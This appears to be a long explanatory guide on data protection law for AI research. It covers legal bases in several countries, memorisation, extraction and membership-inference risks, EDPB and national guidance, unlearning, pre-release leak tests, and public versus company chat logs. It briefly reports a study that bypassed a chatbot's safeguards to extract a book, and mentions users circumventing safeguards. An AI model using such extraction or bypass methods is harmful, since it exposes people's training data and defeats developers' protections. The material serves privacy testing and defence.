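Brazil's data protection law has a separate legal basis for studies by research bodies, which must anonymise the data where possible. Only public bodies and non-profit organisations established in Brazil, with research in their mission, qualify. A foreign university may therefore need a Brazilian partner, and a company needs a different legal basis. In July 2024 the regulator stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the ban in August after Meta agreed to changes. Brazil's internet law, the *Marco Civil*, protects stored private messages and forbids providers to pass on personal data without consent, except in cases defined by law.

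India may soon be the most permissive of the seven for research. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 exempts processing that is necessary for research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers meet government standards. Those standards, issued with the rules of November 2025, include data minimisation and security. The exemption is not limited to universities. The act also does not cover data that people have made public themselves, which would exclude many public posts. Most of the act's duties begin only in May 2027, under the 2025 timetable. Unlawful interception of messages is already an offence under the Telecommunications Act 2023.

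China is stricter than the EU on most of these points. Its Personal Information Protection Law has no legitimate-interest basis and no general basis for research, so a lab usually needs consent, and separate consent for sensitive data or for passing data to another controller. The rules on generative AI exempt research institutions that do not offer their systems to the public, but these institutions must still comply with the privacy law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for state support for AI research but does not remove the need for consent.

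A Chinese partner also has to follow export rules. To send an EU lab the conversations of 1,000 people, including remarks about their health, it will normally need a government-approved standard contract or a certification. Sending sensitive data about more than 10,000 people a year requires a government security assessment.

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a European university's work wherever the data subjects are, so collecting records in a country with looser laws does not exempt the university.

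### Before the US company receives anything

Suppose the invented lab wants the company to label 5,000 masked conversations as its processor. The lab should take these steps in order:

1. Fix the company's role in writing. If it also wants to improve its own product, the lab must treat that as a separate transfer, on the stricter terms already described.
2. Look the company up on the public Data Privacy Framework list. The EDPB expects exporters to check that the certification is active and covers the data in question. If the recipient is a subsidiary, the parent's certification must extend to it. The lab should keep a dated copy of the entry.
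3. Sign a data processing agreement, which the GDPR requires even if the company is certified.
4. Ask who will do the labelling and where. If the company employs a subcontractor in India, the subcontractor must give the same protection, and the company remains liable to the lab for any failure.
5. Sign standard contractual clauses that take effect if the certification lapses or the framework falls, and assess American law now. The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations in New York is a reminder that a court can override a promise to delete.
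6. Tell the volunteers the company's name, that their data will go to the United States and which transfer tool protects them. The project's public notice should give the same information to the other people in the conversations. A Danish lab relying on section 10 may also need its authority's permission.
7. Give the labellers a view of the conversations on a server in Europe instead of sending files. This is still a transfer, but the lab can end access in a minute and no copies need to remain in the United States.

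If the company is not certified and will not sign the clauses, the lab should have the conversations labelled in Europe.

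## Training and releasing a model built on personal records

Under the lab's access terms, model weights can leave the secure environment only after the lab has tested them for personal data. The test matters because language models sometimes repeat text from their training data, and anyone who downloads the weights can search for that text for as long as they like. Releasing the model also releases any personal data they can find with reasonable effort.

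### How a model can repeat what it read

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each training example adjusts the weights so that the real continuation becomes more likely. The model mostly learns patterns that many texts share, such as "regards" after "kind". But if a passage occurs many times, or is so odd that no general pattern predicts it, the model may learn the passage itself, which researchers call memorisation. Given the opening words, it can then supply the rest. Recovering memorised text from a model is called extraction.

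Membership inference reveals less. The tester already has a record, or knows a good deal about a person, and tries to work out whether the developer used that record in training. One sign is that the model predicts the text better than similar text outside the training data. The harm depends on the dataset. Learning that Ilse took part in a study of chatbot misunderstandings would hardly hurt her, but if the developer had used only messages from people in treatment for depression, learning that hers were included would reveal her diagnosis.

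### What researchers have measured

Many measurements of memorisation use books, because researchers can compare the output with the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. For an older Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4%. The models had memorised much less of most other books tested.

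Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage copying, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the same book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They got 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. The results show that a model can store very long passages, but these models are no longer the newest, and a bestseller widely quoted online is a poor guide to the risk for one private email.

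Three things change the risk for personal records.

Duplication has the largest known effect. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a sequence occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once. Email is especially exposed. If every reply in a ten-message thread quotes everything before it, the first message appears ten times. A lab should therefore delete quoted text as well as identical files before training.

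Larger models memorise more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues gave one family of models the openings of training passages, many of which appeared more than once in the training data. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that the model completed correctly by about 19 percentage points. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 4 billion parameters, it can store 1.8 gigabytes, which is more than the roughly 1.2 gigabytes of conversations held by the invented lab. That capacity must also hold everything the model learned earlier, but the lab cannot assume that its collection is too big to memorise.

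Fine-tuning on a small private collection is riskier than adding the same records to a large general one, because the developer usually trains on the small collection several times and does so near the end of training. *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on repeated sensitive data raised leakage from 0–5% to 60–75% in tests on GPT-2, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The repetition was deliberate and the models were small, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a typical project should expect.

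Membership inference has also been more successful against fine-tuned models than against models after general training alone. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested attacks on models of up to a billion parameters at that earlier stage. In realistic conditions, the attacks had a less than 0.7 chance of ranking a text used in training above one that was not, where 0.5 is guesswork. Fu et al. (2024) reached about 0.9 on fine-tuned models.

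### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model is not always anonymous, even though it consists of numbers. Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer fine-tunes on a person's voice to imitate it. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every data subject: that someone could extract training data about them directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. As with datasets, the test covers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

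The test is demanding because it must be met "for any data subject". A model that has memorised one volunteer's address fails, however well it protects the other 999. However, under the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation, an attack is not effective enough to count if the attacker gets one employee's salary right but cannot tell which of the guesses is correct.

An authority may also accept less testing for a model that only a few employees can use than for one that anyone can download. Output filters offer little protection for a downloadable model because they don't stop people from examining its weights.

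The opinion has a long list of evidence for authorities to look for. A developer should be able to show:

- how it chose its sources, and what personal data it removed or pseudonymised before training;
- what it did during training to limit memorisation, for example with differential privacy;
- how much training data it used relative to the number of parameters;
- who tested the model, when, against which attacks and with what results;
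- its impact assessment, the advice of its data protection officer and what it told users about the remaining risks.

None of these items is conclusive alone. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covers. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer's measures worked, it can find a breach of the accountability principle even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. A lab that plans to claim anonymity therefore has to start documenting its work before training, because it cannot reconstruct some of this evidence later.

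### The dispute with Hamburg

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023.

The Hamburg authority bases its argument on how a model handles text. A name such as "Mia Müller" enters training as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely fragments are to follow one another. The authority argues that these fragments and probabilities do not point to any particular person, unlike a vehicle identification number, which points to a particular car and so to its owner. It also doubts that the possibility of extracting memorised data changes this, because an attacker needs skill, time and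 usually the original training data to tell a memorised fact from an invented one, and bypassing safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

As a result, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. A company can also lawfully use a model whose developer broke the law in training it, although the developer remains responsible for that breach.

The argument about fragments is the weaker one. Computers store every document as numbers, and a letter about Mia Müller is still about her when each character is stored as a code. The test is whether the model can reproduce the statement about her. The EDPB similarly explains that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. The argument about effort is better, at least for a huge model whose training data included someone's name only once. It is less convincing for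 weights on a public website, where no safeguard limits attempts to extract data, and for conversations whose authors can recognise their own words.

Other German and Swiss readings were more cautious even before the opinion. The law firm VISCHER (2024) treated the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depended on which prompts people were reasonably likely to use in each application. Baden-Wuerttemberg's data protection authority wanted providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

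A lab in Hamburg would be unwise to rely on the 2024 paper, because another authority can ask the EDPB for a binding decision if a national authority declines to follow the EDPB's opinion.

#### Later guidance and rulings

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the opinion into a working method in July 2025. The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including duplicate or rare records in the training data, many parameters relative to the amount of training data, and fine-tuning on personal data. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but the absence of all of them does not prove that the model is safe.

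In its example, which is close to the invented lab's situation, a hospital fine-tunes a language model trained on public text on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try stronger attacks to measure the risk for the reports separately. The second option takes more work, but the hospital learns whether it is protecting public facts or patients' secrets.

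The CNIL also accepts that a system built around a non-anonymous model can fall outside the GDPR for its users if they cannot access the weights and robust measures keep personal data out of the answers. The provider must prove this by testing the system against attacks. If someone later extracts data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model. A provider that did a sound analysis is not necessarily at fault if an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible.

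Standard tests are still in development. The CNIL's *PANAME* announcement describes an 18-month project to build a shared software library for these tests, and in March 2026 the partners invited organisations to try the library.

As of early December 2026, the CJEU appears not to have ruled on whether model weights can be personal data. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions in copyright cases about whether models contain copies of their training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither case concerned the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning would count against the Hamburg view.

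### If the training was unlawful

Whether a model still contains personal data also affects what happens when its developer had no legal basis for the training. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What it means for later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the same controller uses it | The authority decides case by case. If the controller relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it. |
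| The model retains personal data, and another controller uses it | The new controller must have checked where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a breach. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not make that unlawful. |

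In the third situation, the authority can still punish the developer for the unlawful training, and it can order the erasure of the dataset or the model if that is proportionate. The developer also has to prove that the model is anonymous.

Most researchers will meet the second situation, because they usually start from somebody else's model. A lab that downloads a model should search for decisions against the model's developer, read what the developer discloses about its data, and keep a note of both. A lab in Italy should also take advice on national law, because Italian law bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

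### Removing a person from a trained model

If Ilse withdraws after the lab has fine-tuned its model, deleting her conversations from the training set does not change the weights. If the model is anonymous, the lab does not have to do anything more to it. If it is not anonymous, her rights also apply to the model, though the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) allows the controller to take cost and difficulty into account.

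Retraining without her data is the most reliable remedy. This can be prohibitively expensive for the developer of a large general model, and the CNIL accepts that such a developer may in principle refuse a public figure who asks to be removed from the model. By contrast, it says that the provider of an insurance model that reveals the settlement of a customer's claim must find a solution. The invented lab has little reason to refuse, because it can return to the model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning. It can also handle several requests together, though it should retrain at least every three months to meet the GDPR's extended deadline for responding.

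*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) found that retraining a model without some people's details can cause it to memorise other people's. The lab therefore has to repeat its tests on every new version.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a model without retraining it from scratch. It takes less computation but often hides information instead of deleting it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model smaller, raised the figure to 83%. The EDPB's draft on web scraping mentions unlearning only as a possible alternative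 if the technology comes to guarantee deletion. A lab should therefore not promise volunteers that unlearning will delete their records.

Output filters block personal data in a model's answers but leave the data in the model. The CNIL recommends general rules, such as detecting and replacing personal details in answers, over a list of people who have objected. Such a list is itself sensitive, and gaps in the answers can reveal who is on it. Filters that look for exact copies miss close paraphrases. Output filters are useful while people wait for the next retraining, but only if the lab runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who has the weights can leave the filter out.

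No remedy works well after an open release. The lab can publish a new version and ask users to switch, but the CNIL points out that people modify, fine-tune and combine open models and release the results, so one model can lead to many others.

### Why a test set stays personal data

Testing a model on Ilse's conversation is safer than training on it in one respect, because testing does not change the weights and so the model cannot memorise the conversation. But the test data need protection for longer. After training, the lab may be able to delete the conversations and keep only an anonymous model, whereas a test set is useful only while people can read the questions and check the answers. Unless the lab edits every item so that nobody is identifiable, the set remains personal data, and each new evaluation needs a purpose and a legal basis.

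Removal is simpler, however, because no model retains the conversations that the lab deletes.

Publication takes away this advantage. People copy popular test sets into code repositories, papers and training data, and later models learn from them. This inflates the models' scores and also harms privacy, because models memorise text best when it is repeated. A lab can add a unique marker to the file so that developers can find and exclude it, but this works only if they look for the marker, and copies of single conversations may not include it.

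### Tests before the lab releases its weights

The lab has to prepare for the tests before training. It should keep 100 randomly chosen volunteers out of the fine-tuning data to compare with the other 900. It should also leave out every conversation in the test set and add invented people with invented phone numbers to the fine-tuning data, some once and others five or twenty times. After removing duplicates, it trains on about 178,000 conversations.

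| Test | What the lab compares | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the invented people | Details added once, five times and twenty times | The model reproduces a detail that the lab added only once |
| Give the model the opening of each training conversation | The original model, and the 100 volunteers left out | It supplies anything that identifies a real person, or long private passages that the original model cannot produce |
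| Ask about volunteers and the people they mention | The original model's answers | It gives a correct private fact that guesswork does not explain |
| Try to tell who was in the training data | The 900 volunteers and the other 100 | It picks out clearly more of the 900 than chance would |
| Repeat everything after compressing and further training the weights | The earlier results | Any of the above |

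The second test should cover every conversation, because if the lab tested only 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 178 conversations. The lab should compare the output with the names, addresses and towns it has on file, because its masking tool may have left hundreds of real details in the text. An invented name in the output shows that the model has memorised a passage that might also describe someone's illness, even though the name itself is not a leak.

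Membership results are harder to interpret. Suppose the lab sets its method so that it wrongly identifies one of the 100 people left out of training as a member. By chance, it would then identify about nine of the 900 people included. But with so small a comparison group, the true error rate could be around 5%, so even identifying 45 would not be clear evidence that the method can detect membership, though identifying 90 would be. The lab should combine all of a volunteer's conversations for this test, since weak signals from 200 conversations can add up to a strong one.

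An attacker who applied the same method to 10,000 people, including the 900 volunteers, would pick 90 of the volunteers and, at a 1% error rate, 91 others, so only about half the picks would be right. But a colleague who already suspects that Ilse took part starts with much better odds. The lab should therefore not release the weights openly on the argument that the method identifies nobody.

Someone who did not build the model should run the tests, and the lab should write down which results would prevent release before anyone has a paper that depends on it. If a test fails, the lab should find and fix the cause, such as a missed duplicate or too many passes over the data, then retrain from the original model and repeat every test. Unlearning only the passage that the test extracted would leave other memorized passages in the model. If the new version also fails, the weights should stay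 in the secure environment, where approved researchers can use the model without taking a copy.

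## What data AI researchers end up with

Most AI researchers use collections of personal records that others have released, or read what AI companies publish about their own logs, rather than collecting records themselves. Few collections have been released, and most of the well-known ones come from the United States.

### Two companies' email

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. While investigating it, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put Enron employees' email online, on 26 March 2003 according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. Many messages contained details such as social security numbers, and Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) reported that many of these were removed at Enron's request. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT later bought the data, and staff at the research institute SRI repaired the files. According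 to the CALO Project's *Enron Email Dataset*, the resulting dataset contains about half a million messages, without attachments, from about 150 people, mostly senior managers.

Ten years after the Enron emails were released, people were still finding private material in them. ComplexDiscovery recorded that Amazon, which had hosted a copy since 2012, took it down in May 2013 while lawyers were debating how much personal information it held. *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (2013) describes a new version, released that month, that left out more than 10,000 items of private, health and financial information. Some of the harm came from ordinary office correspondence. In MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails*, a former manager named Kaminski said he was most disturbed to see his exchanges about staff complaints and job candidates become public.

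If a European regulator and university repeated these steps today, they would get into trouble at publication:

| Step | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The company stores its employees' work email | Lawful with a legal basis and proper notice to staff |
| The regulator obtains the email | Probably lawful, if the law gives it the task of investigating |
| The regulator publishes whole mailboxes | Fails data minimisation, because the public does not need job evaluations and diagnoses to follow an investigation |
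| A university acquires and repairs the files | Possible for a defined study, with a legal basis, an Article 9 exception and any notice that Article 14 requires |
| The university offers them to anyone | Conflicts with purpose limitation, and no transfer tool covers unknown recipients abroad |
| Others remove private items ten years later | Too late to protect people from the copies already in circulation |

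A European lab that downloads Enron's email today cannot argue that the employees manifestly made their messages public, because the regulator published them. National research law may still allow the lab to use the email for a specific study, but the lab should choose a cleaned version.

The *Avocado Research Email Collection*, which Oard, Webber and colleagues (2015) compiled from the mail of a defunct technology company, is more tightly controlled. NYU's *Text Data Mining* explains that the compilers started with 282 accounts, that three yielded nothing, and that some did not belong to humans. Users must sign the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement*, which warns of sensitive personal information and permits linguistic research and technology development. The data's owner, the firm Sherwood Partners, gave permission.

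### Chatbot, search and phone records

WildChat is the largest of the main public chatbot collections. Its creators gave people who opted in free access to ChatGPT's models in return for their conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first version, which had a million conversations. The newest, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025. Anyone can download 3.2 million of its conversations, but the creators release the *WildChat-4.8M-Full* version, which includes toxic content, only to people who explain why they need it in more detail than "for research purposes."

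The WildChat dataset replaces IP addresses with codes and includes each user's country, state and browser details. *WildFeedback* (2024) points out that researchers could use this information to infer which conversations came from the same person. A European lab should therefore treat WildChat as personal data, even though its licence allows almost any use.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is older. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, which visitors to two free websites held between April and August 2023.

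A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), extends *ShareChat*'s set of publicly shared conversations and adds new ones every week. By 9 September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations, including more than 100,000 from 2026. It keeps the harmful output that other collections often remove, so that researchers can study it. The maintainers approve each user by hand and forbid commercial use, redistribution and attempts to identify anyone. When someone asks them to remove a conversation, they also erase the older versions of the dataset that contained it, and users must delete their copies once notified. This arrangement, which Enron's employees did not have, still depends on users reading their notifications.

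Some researchers recruit people instead. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reuses PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations from participants in several countries. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on a commercial panel of 2,626 paid American volunteers, whose ChatGPT and Gemini histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, promises academics access to part of its data under an agreement.

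Researchers have fewer datasets to choose from for search and phone use. Microsoft's ORCAS, from 2020, links about 10 million different Bing queries to the pages people clicked, but does not include individual users' search histories. GLOBEM, from 2022, has phone and wearable-sensor data on 497 people at an American university.

| Collection | Size | Period | Origin | Consent | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
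| Enron | About 500,000 emails | Published 2003 | Regulator's investigation | None | Open download |
| Avocado | 279 email accounts | Released 2015 | Defunct company | From the data's owner | Signed agreement |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | April–August 2023 | Free chatbot websites | Users accepted the sites' terms | Licence agreement |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3.2 million conversations, or 4.7 million with toxic ones | April 2023–July 2025 | Free access to ChatGPT's models | Opt-in | Open download; full version on request |
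| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | Released 2024 | Recruited participants | To the study | Public release |
| *ShareChat* | 142,808 conversations | April 2023–October 2025 | Public share links | To sharing, not to research | Non-commercial licence |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | To September 2026 | Public share links | To sharing, not to research | Non-commercial, approved by hand |

These numbers are tiny compared with the companies' own logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT took about a minute and a half to receive 2.5 million messages, the total number of turns in the first WildChat dataset.

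### What companies learn from their own logs

AI companies mostly study their logs by having a language model read them. In OpenAI's main usage study, software stripped identifying details from ChatGPT messages, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages," according to a passage that the HBS AI Institute quotes. The institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

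*Signals individual data* (2026), which OpenAI updates regularly, gives the share of messages by topic, by region and by users' stated age from July 2024 to September 2026. Anyone may reuse the figures under the licence terms in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), but OpenAI does not release the underlying messages. The data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

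*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays people outside its staff to read users' messages. OpenAI can therefore arrange for outsiders to read conversations when it wants to, though contractors who follow its instructions are easier to control than independent researchers.

Anthropic's Insights system, introduced in *Clio* (2024), groups similar conversations and describes each group, so most staff see only the descriptions. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations every day and releases monthly totals. It also links the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Another Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code.

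Microsoft has published similar work. In *Where can AI be used?* (2026), a model matched about 200,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to work activities. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses Copilot logs that cannot be released, so the researchers repeated the analysis on WildChat to give others a version they could check.

#### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its logs. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describe the procedure:

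1. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user.
2. They tried the questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
4. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, from April and May 2026. The system grouped the answers and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts.
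5. Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing the results.

The researchers never saw a conversation. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, misuse, confidential information or factual accuracy.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as legal or financial work, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. The other two groups had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic reported on the project in August.

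Anthropic removed or edited about 2% to 3% of the group descriptions it reviewed, mainly where they explained how people had got around Claude's safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading answers. The pilot did not include business customers' conversations.

Anthropic aimed to make the released results anonymous and assessed them against the three criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify users. The specialists identified no one, although they linked one group description to a popular open-source program. This is good evidence that the published summaries are safe, but it doesn't show whether the conversations themselves could be released.

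### What outsiders cannot check

Rare harms are the hardest to study this way. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain two or three such conversations, and a system that hides small groups would probably never show them as a separate category. Even if it did, an outsider could not read the conversations to see what the chatbot had said or whether the person was joking.

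Researchers also lack data on long conversations. A model might behave well for ten messages but gradually come to agree with everything by the hundredth, or become more intimate with someone over several months. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends using historical logs to track such changes, but most conversations in the first WildChat had only one exchange. Anthropic's pilot drew a separate random sample for each study and did not let researchers follow people over time.

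*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 553 transcripts, but only 145 were left after the researchers removed very short chats and role-play unrelated to the user's own identity. The 98 from Character.AI averaged 64 turns, long enough to be useful, but the donors had chosen which chats to give. The transcripts also lacked the settings that users or platforms had given each character, so the researchers could not tell how far those settings accounted for a response.

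The same research's data over time came from a separate experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Every participant used the same chatbot, but a month of scheduled sessions is a poor substitute for data from a relationship that someone started because they were lonely.

Companies can study emotional reliance much more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI identified heavy users of its voice mode, surveyed them inside ChatGPT and linked their answers to automated labels on their conversations. Nobody without access to the accounts could repeat this study. On other subjects, companies may not publish the relevant figures. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* compares AI companies' usage reports and notes that none of them estimates how many conversations are political.

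*We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, on the data that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets to provide such a source. It has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users of 52 models. That averages about 470 conversations per model, which may be enough to reveal a large difference between two chatbots but not a rare failure in either.

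### Whether data protection causes the shortage

The GDPR reduces some kinds of data sharing. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) followed 294 website publishers for 21 months and compared those covered by the regulation with those that were not, accounting for where visitors came from. It estimates that the GDPR removed about 1.7 trackers per publisher (95% confidence interval: 1.1 to 2.3). Trackers are code that collects visitors' data, often for other companies.

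*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 6,387 websites and found that the GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.9% after three months and 10% after 18 months. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits, and the smallest sites were among those that lost the most. If the GDPR affects research in the same way, it will hurt small labs more than large companies. But neither study measures research, and advertising data are a weak guide to it because the GDPR gives scientists exemptions that advertisers lack.

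*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reviewed empirical studies up to March 2022 and describes the evidence as modest and scattered. A more useful test would compare how many datasets European and American groups released before and after May 2018, counting datasets with personal records separately from those without. It would still miss projects that researchers abandoned before releasing anything.

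#### The American comparison

The scarcity of public email data in the United States is evidence against blaming the GDPR for such shortages. DataHub's *Enron Email Dataset* (2008), which dates from ten years before the GDPR applied, copies a notice from the dataset's distributor. He wrote that he knew of no other substantial public collection of real email, and attributed this to privacy concerns.

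Email also allows a rough comparison of American and EU law. American federal law requires only one side's consent, so a provider there could build a research collection from willing mailbox owners much more easily than one in the EU. Yet the two best-known American collections come from a company under investigation and one that had closed, neither of which had much power or reason left to keep its email private.

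The comparison is imperfect because American AI companies also serve Europeans and may prefer one policy for everyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic could publish conversations from American users alone, under American law, and have not done so. This suggests that other causes matter more for company logs.

#### Other causes

Companies probably withhold conversations mainly for commercial reasons. Conversations show what customers want and where a product fails, and competitors could use them as training data. Conversations can also contain customers' own secrets. Anthropic's privacy rules for the pilot treat a description that reveals a company's unannounced product as a harm, even if it identifies no person. A company can avoid all these problems by releasing only totals.

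A company's fear of scandal is hard to distinguish from its concern for privacy. AOL withdrew its search logs within days of publishing them, and Amazon removed its copy of the Enron emails after they had been publicly available elsewhere for ten years. The GDPR did not apply in either case. A company that remembers these cases has good reason to refuse even a lawful release, since users may not care whether it was lawful.

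In its pilot of controlled access, Anthropic paid for the computing, and its staff checked every group description by hand. Three studies took from February to August, and Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive. Protecting privacy accounted for much of the expense and labor, so methods that require less of both could allow more studies without any change in the law.

Litigation gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs, because stored conversations can become evidence. In one case, a court ordered the disclosure of millions of ChatGPT conversations to news organisations. If conversations were published, any potential plaintiff could read them without a court order. It is unclear how much this risk has influenced companies' decisions.

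Platform terms and ethics boards seem to be weaker explanations. *sharetrawl* has collected conversations from nine services, even though its users are instructed to respect the platforms' terms. A university's ethics board can stop it from releasing volunteers' messages but has no power to make OpenAI release anything.

Data protection most affects sharing by European universities that already hold records. It can prevent them from offering an open download and make a shared collection expensive to run. When companies withhold logs, data protection is more often one reason among several, and repealing the GDPR would not oblige any company to share. EU law sometimes requires companies to share data. Large platforms must give data to vetted researchers, and Google must give search data to rivals.

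### How the available records differ from ordinary use

Public collections are often less useful than their size suggests. The researchers behind *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) wanted varied English conversations from WildChat-4.8M that were not already in the first WildChat:

| After this step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Start with the full collection | 4,743,336 |
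| Remove toxic conversations | 3,199,860 |
| Remove duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove those already in the first WildChat | 2,110,103 |
| Keep only English | 1,016,665 |
| Remove heavily repeated wording | 247,830 |

Researchers ended up with about 5% of the full collection. Filtering out repetition removed three quarters of the English conversations, which suggests that much of the traffic came from people or programs repeatedly submitting nearly the same request. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in the later data and used only conversations from before September 2024, which excluded almost all of the newest year.

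People who use a free service in exchange for their conversations may also have unusual reasons for using it. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that they might use WildChat for sensitive or forbidden tasks. About a third of the full WildChat collection is toxic by its creators' measure. A developer who used that share to estimate how often ordinary customers abuse a chatbot would probably get far too high a figure.

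Researchers cause part of the language skew. Only about half of WildChat-4.8M is in English after deduplication, but many teams discard the rest because their tools or annotators work in English. *Trust No Bot* and OpenAI's study of emotional use both excluded non-English conversations. A safety failure that occurs mainly in Polish could therefore go unnoticed even if it is in the public data.

Collections of publicly shared conversations overrepresent whatever is easy to find. Grok supplies a third of *sharetrawl*, but it may not have a third of all chatbot users. The mix of services affects any overall figure. A model classified 10.4% of the Grok conversations as harmful, but only 4.1% of those from ChatGPT. The overall rate would be 7.3% in a collection split evenly between the two, but 4.8% in one with nine ChatGPT conversations for every one from Grok. Researchers should therefore report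 such rates separately for each service.

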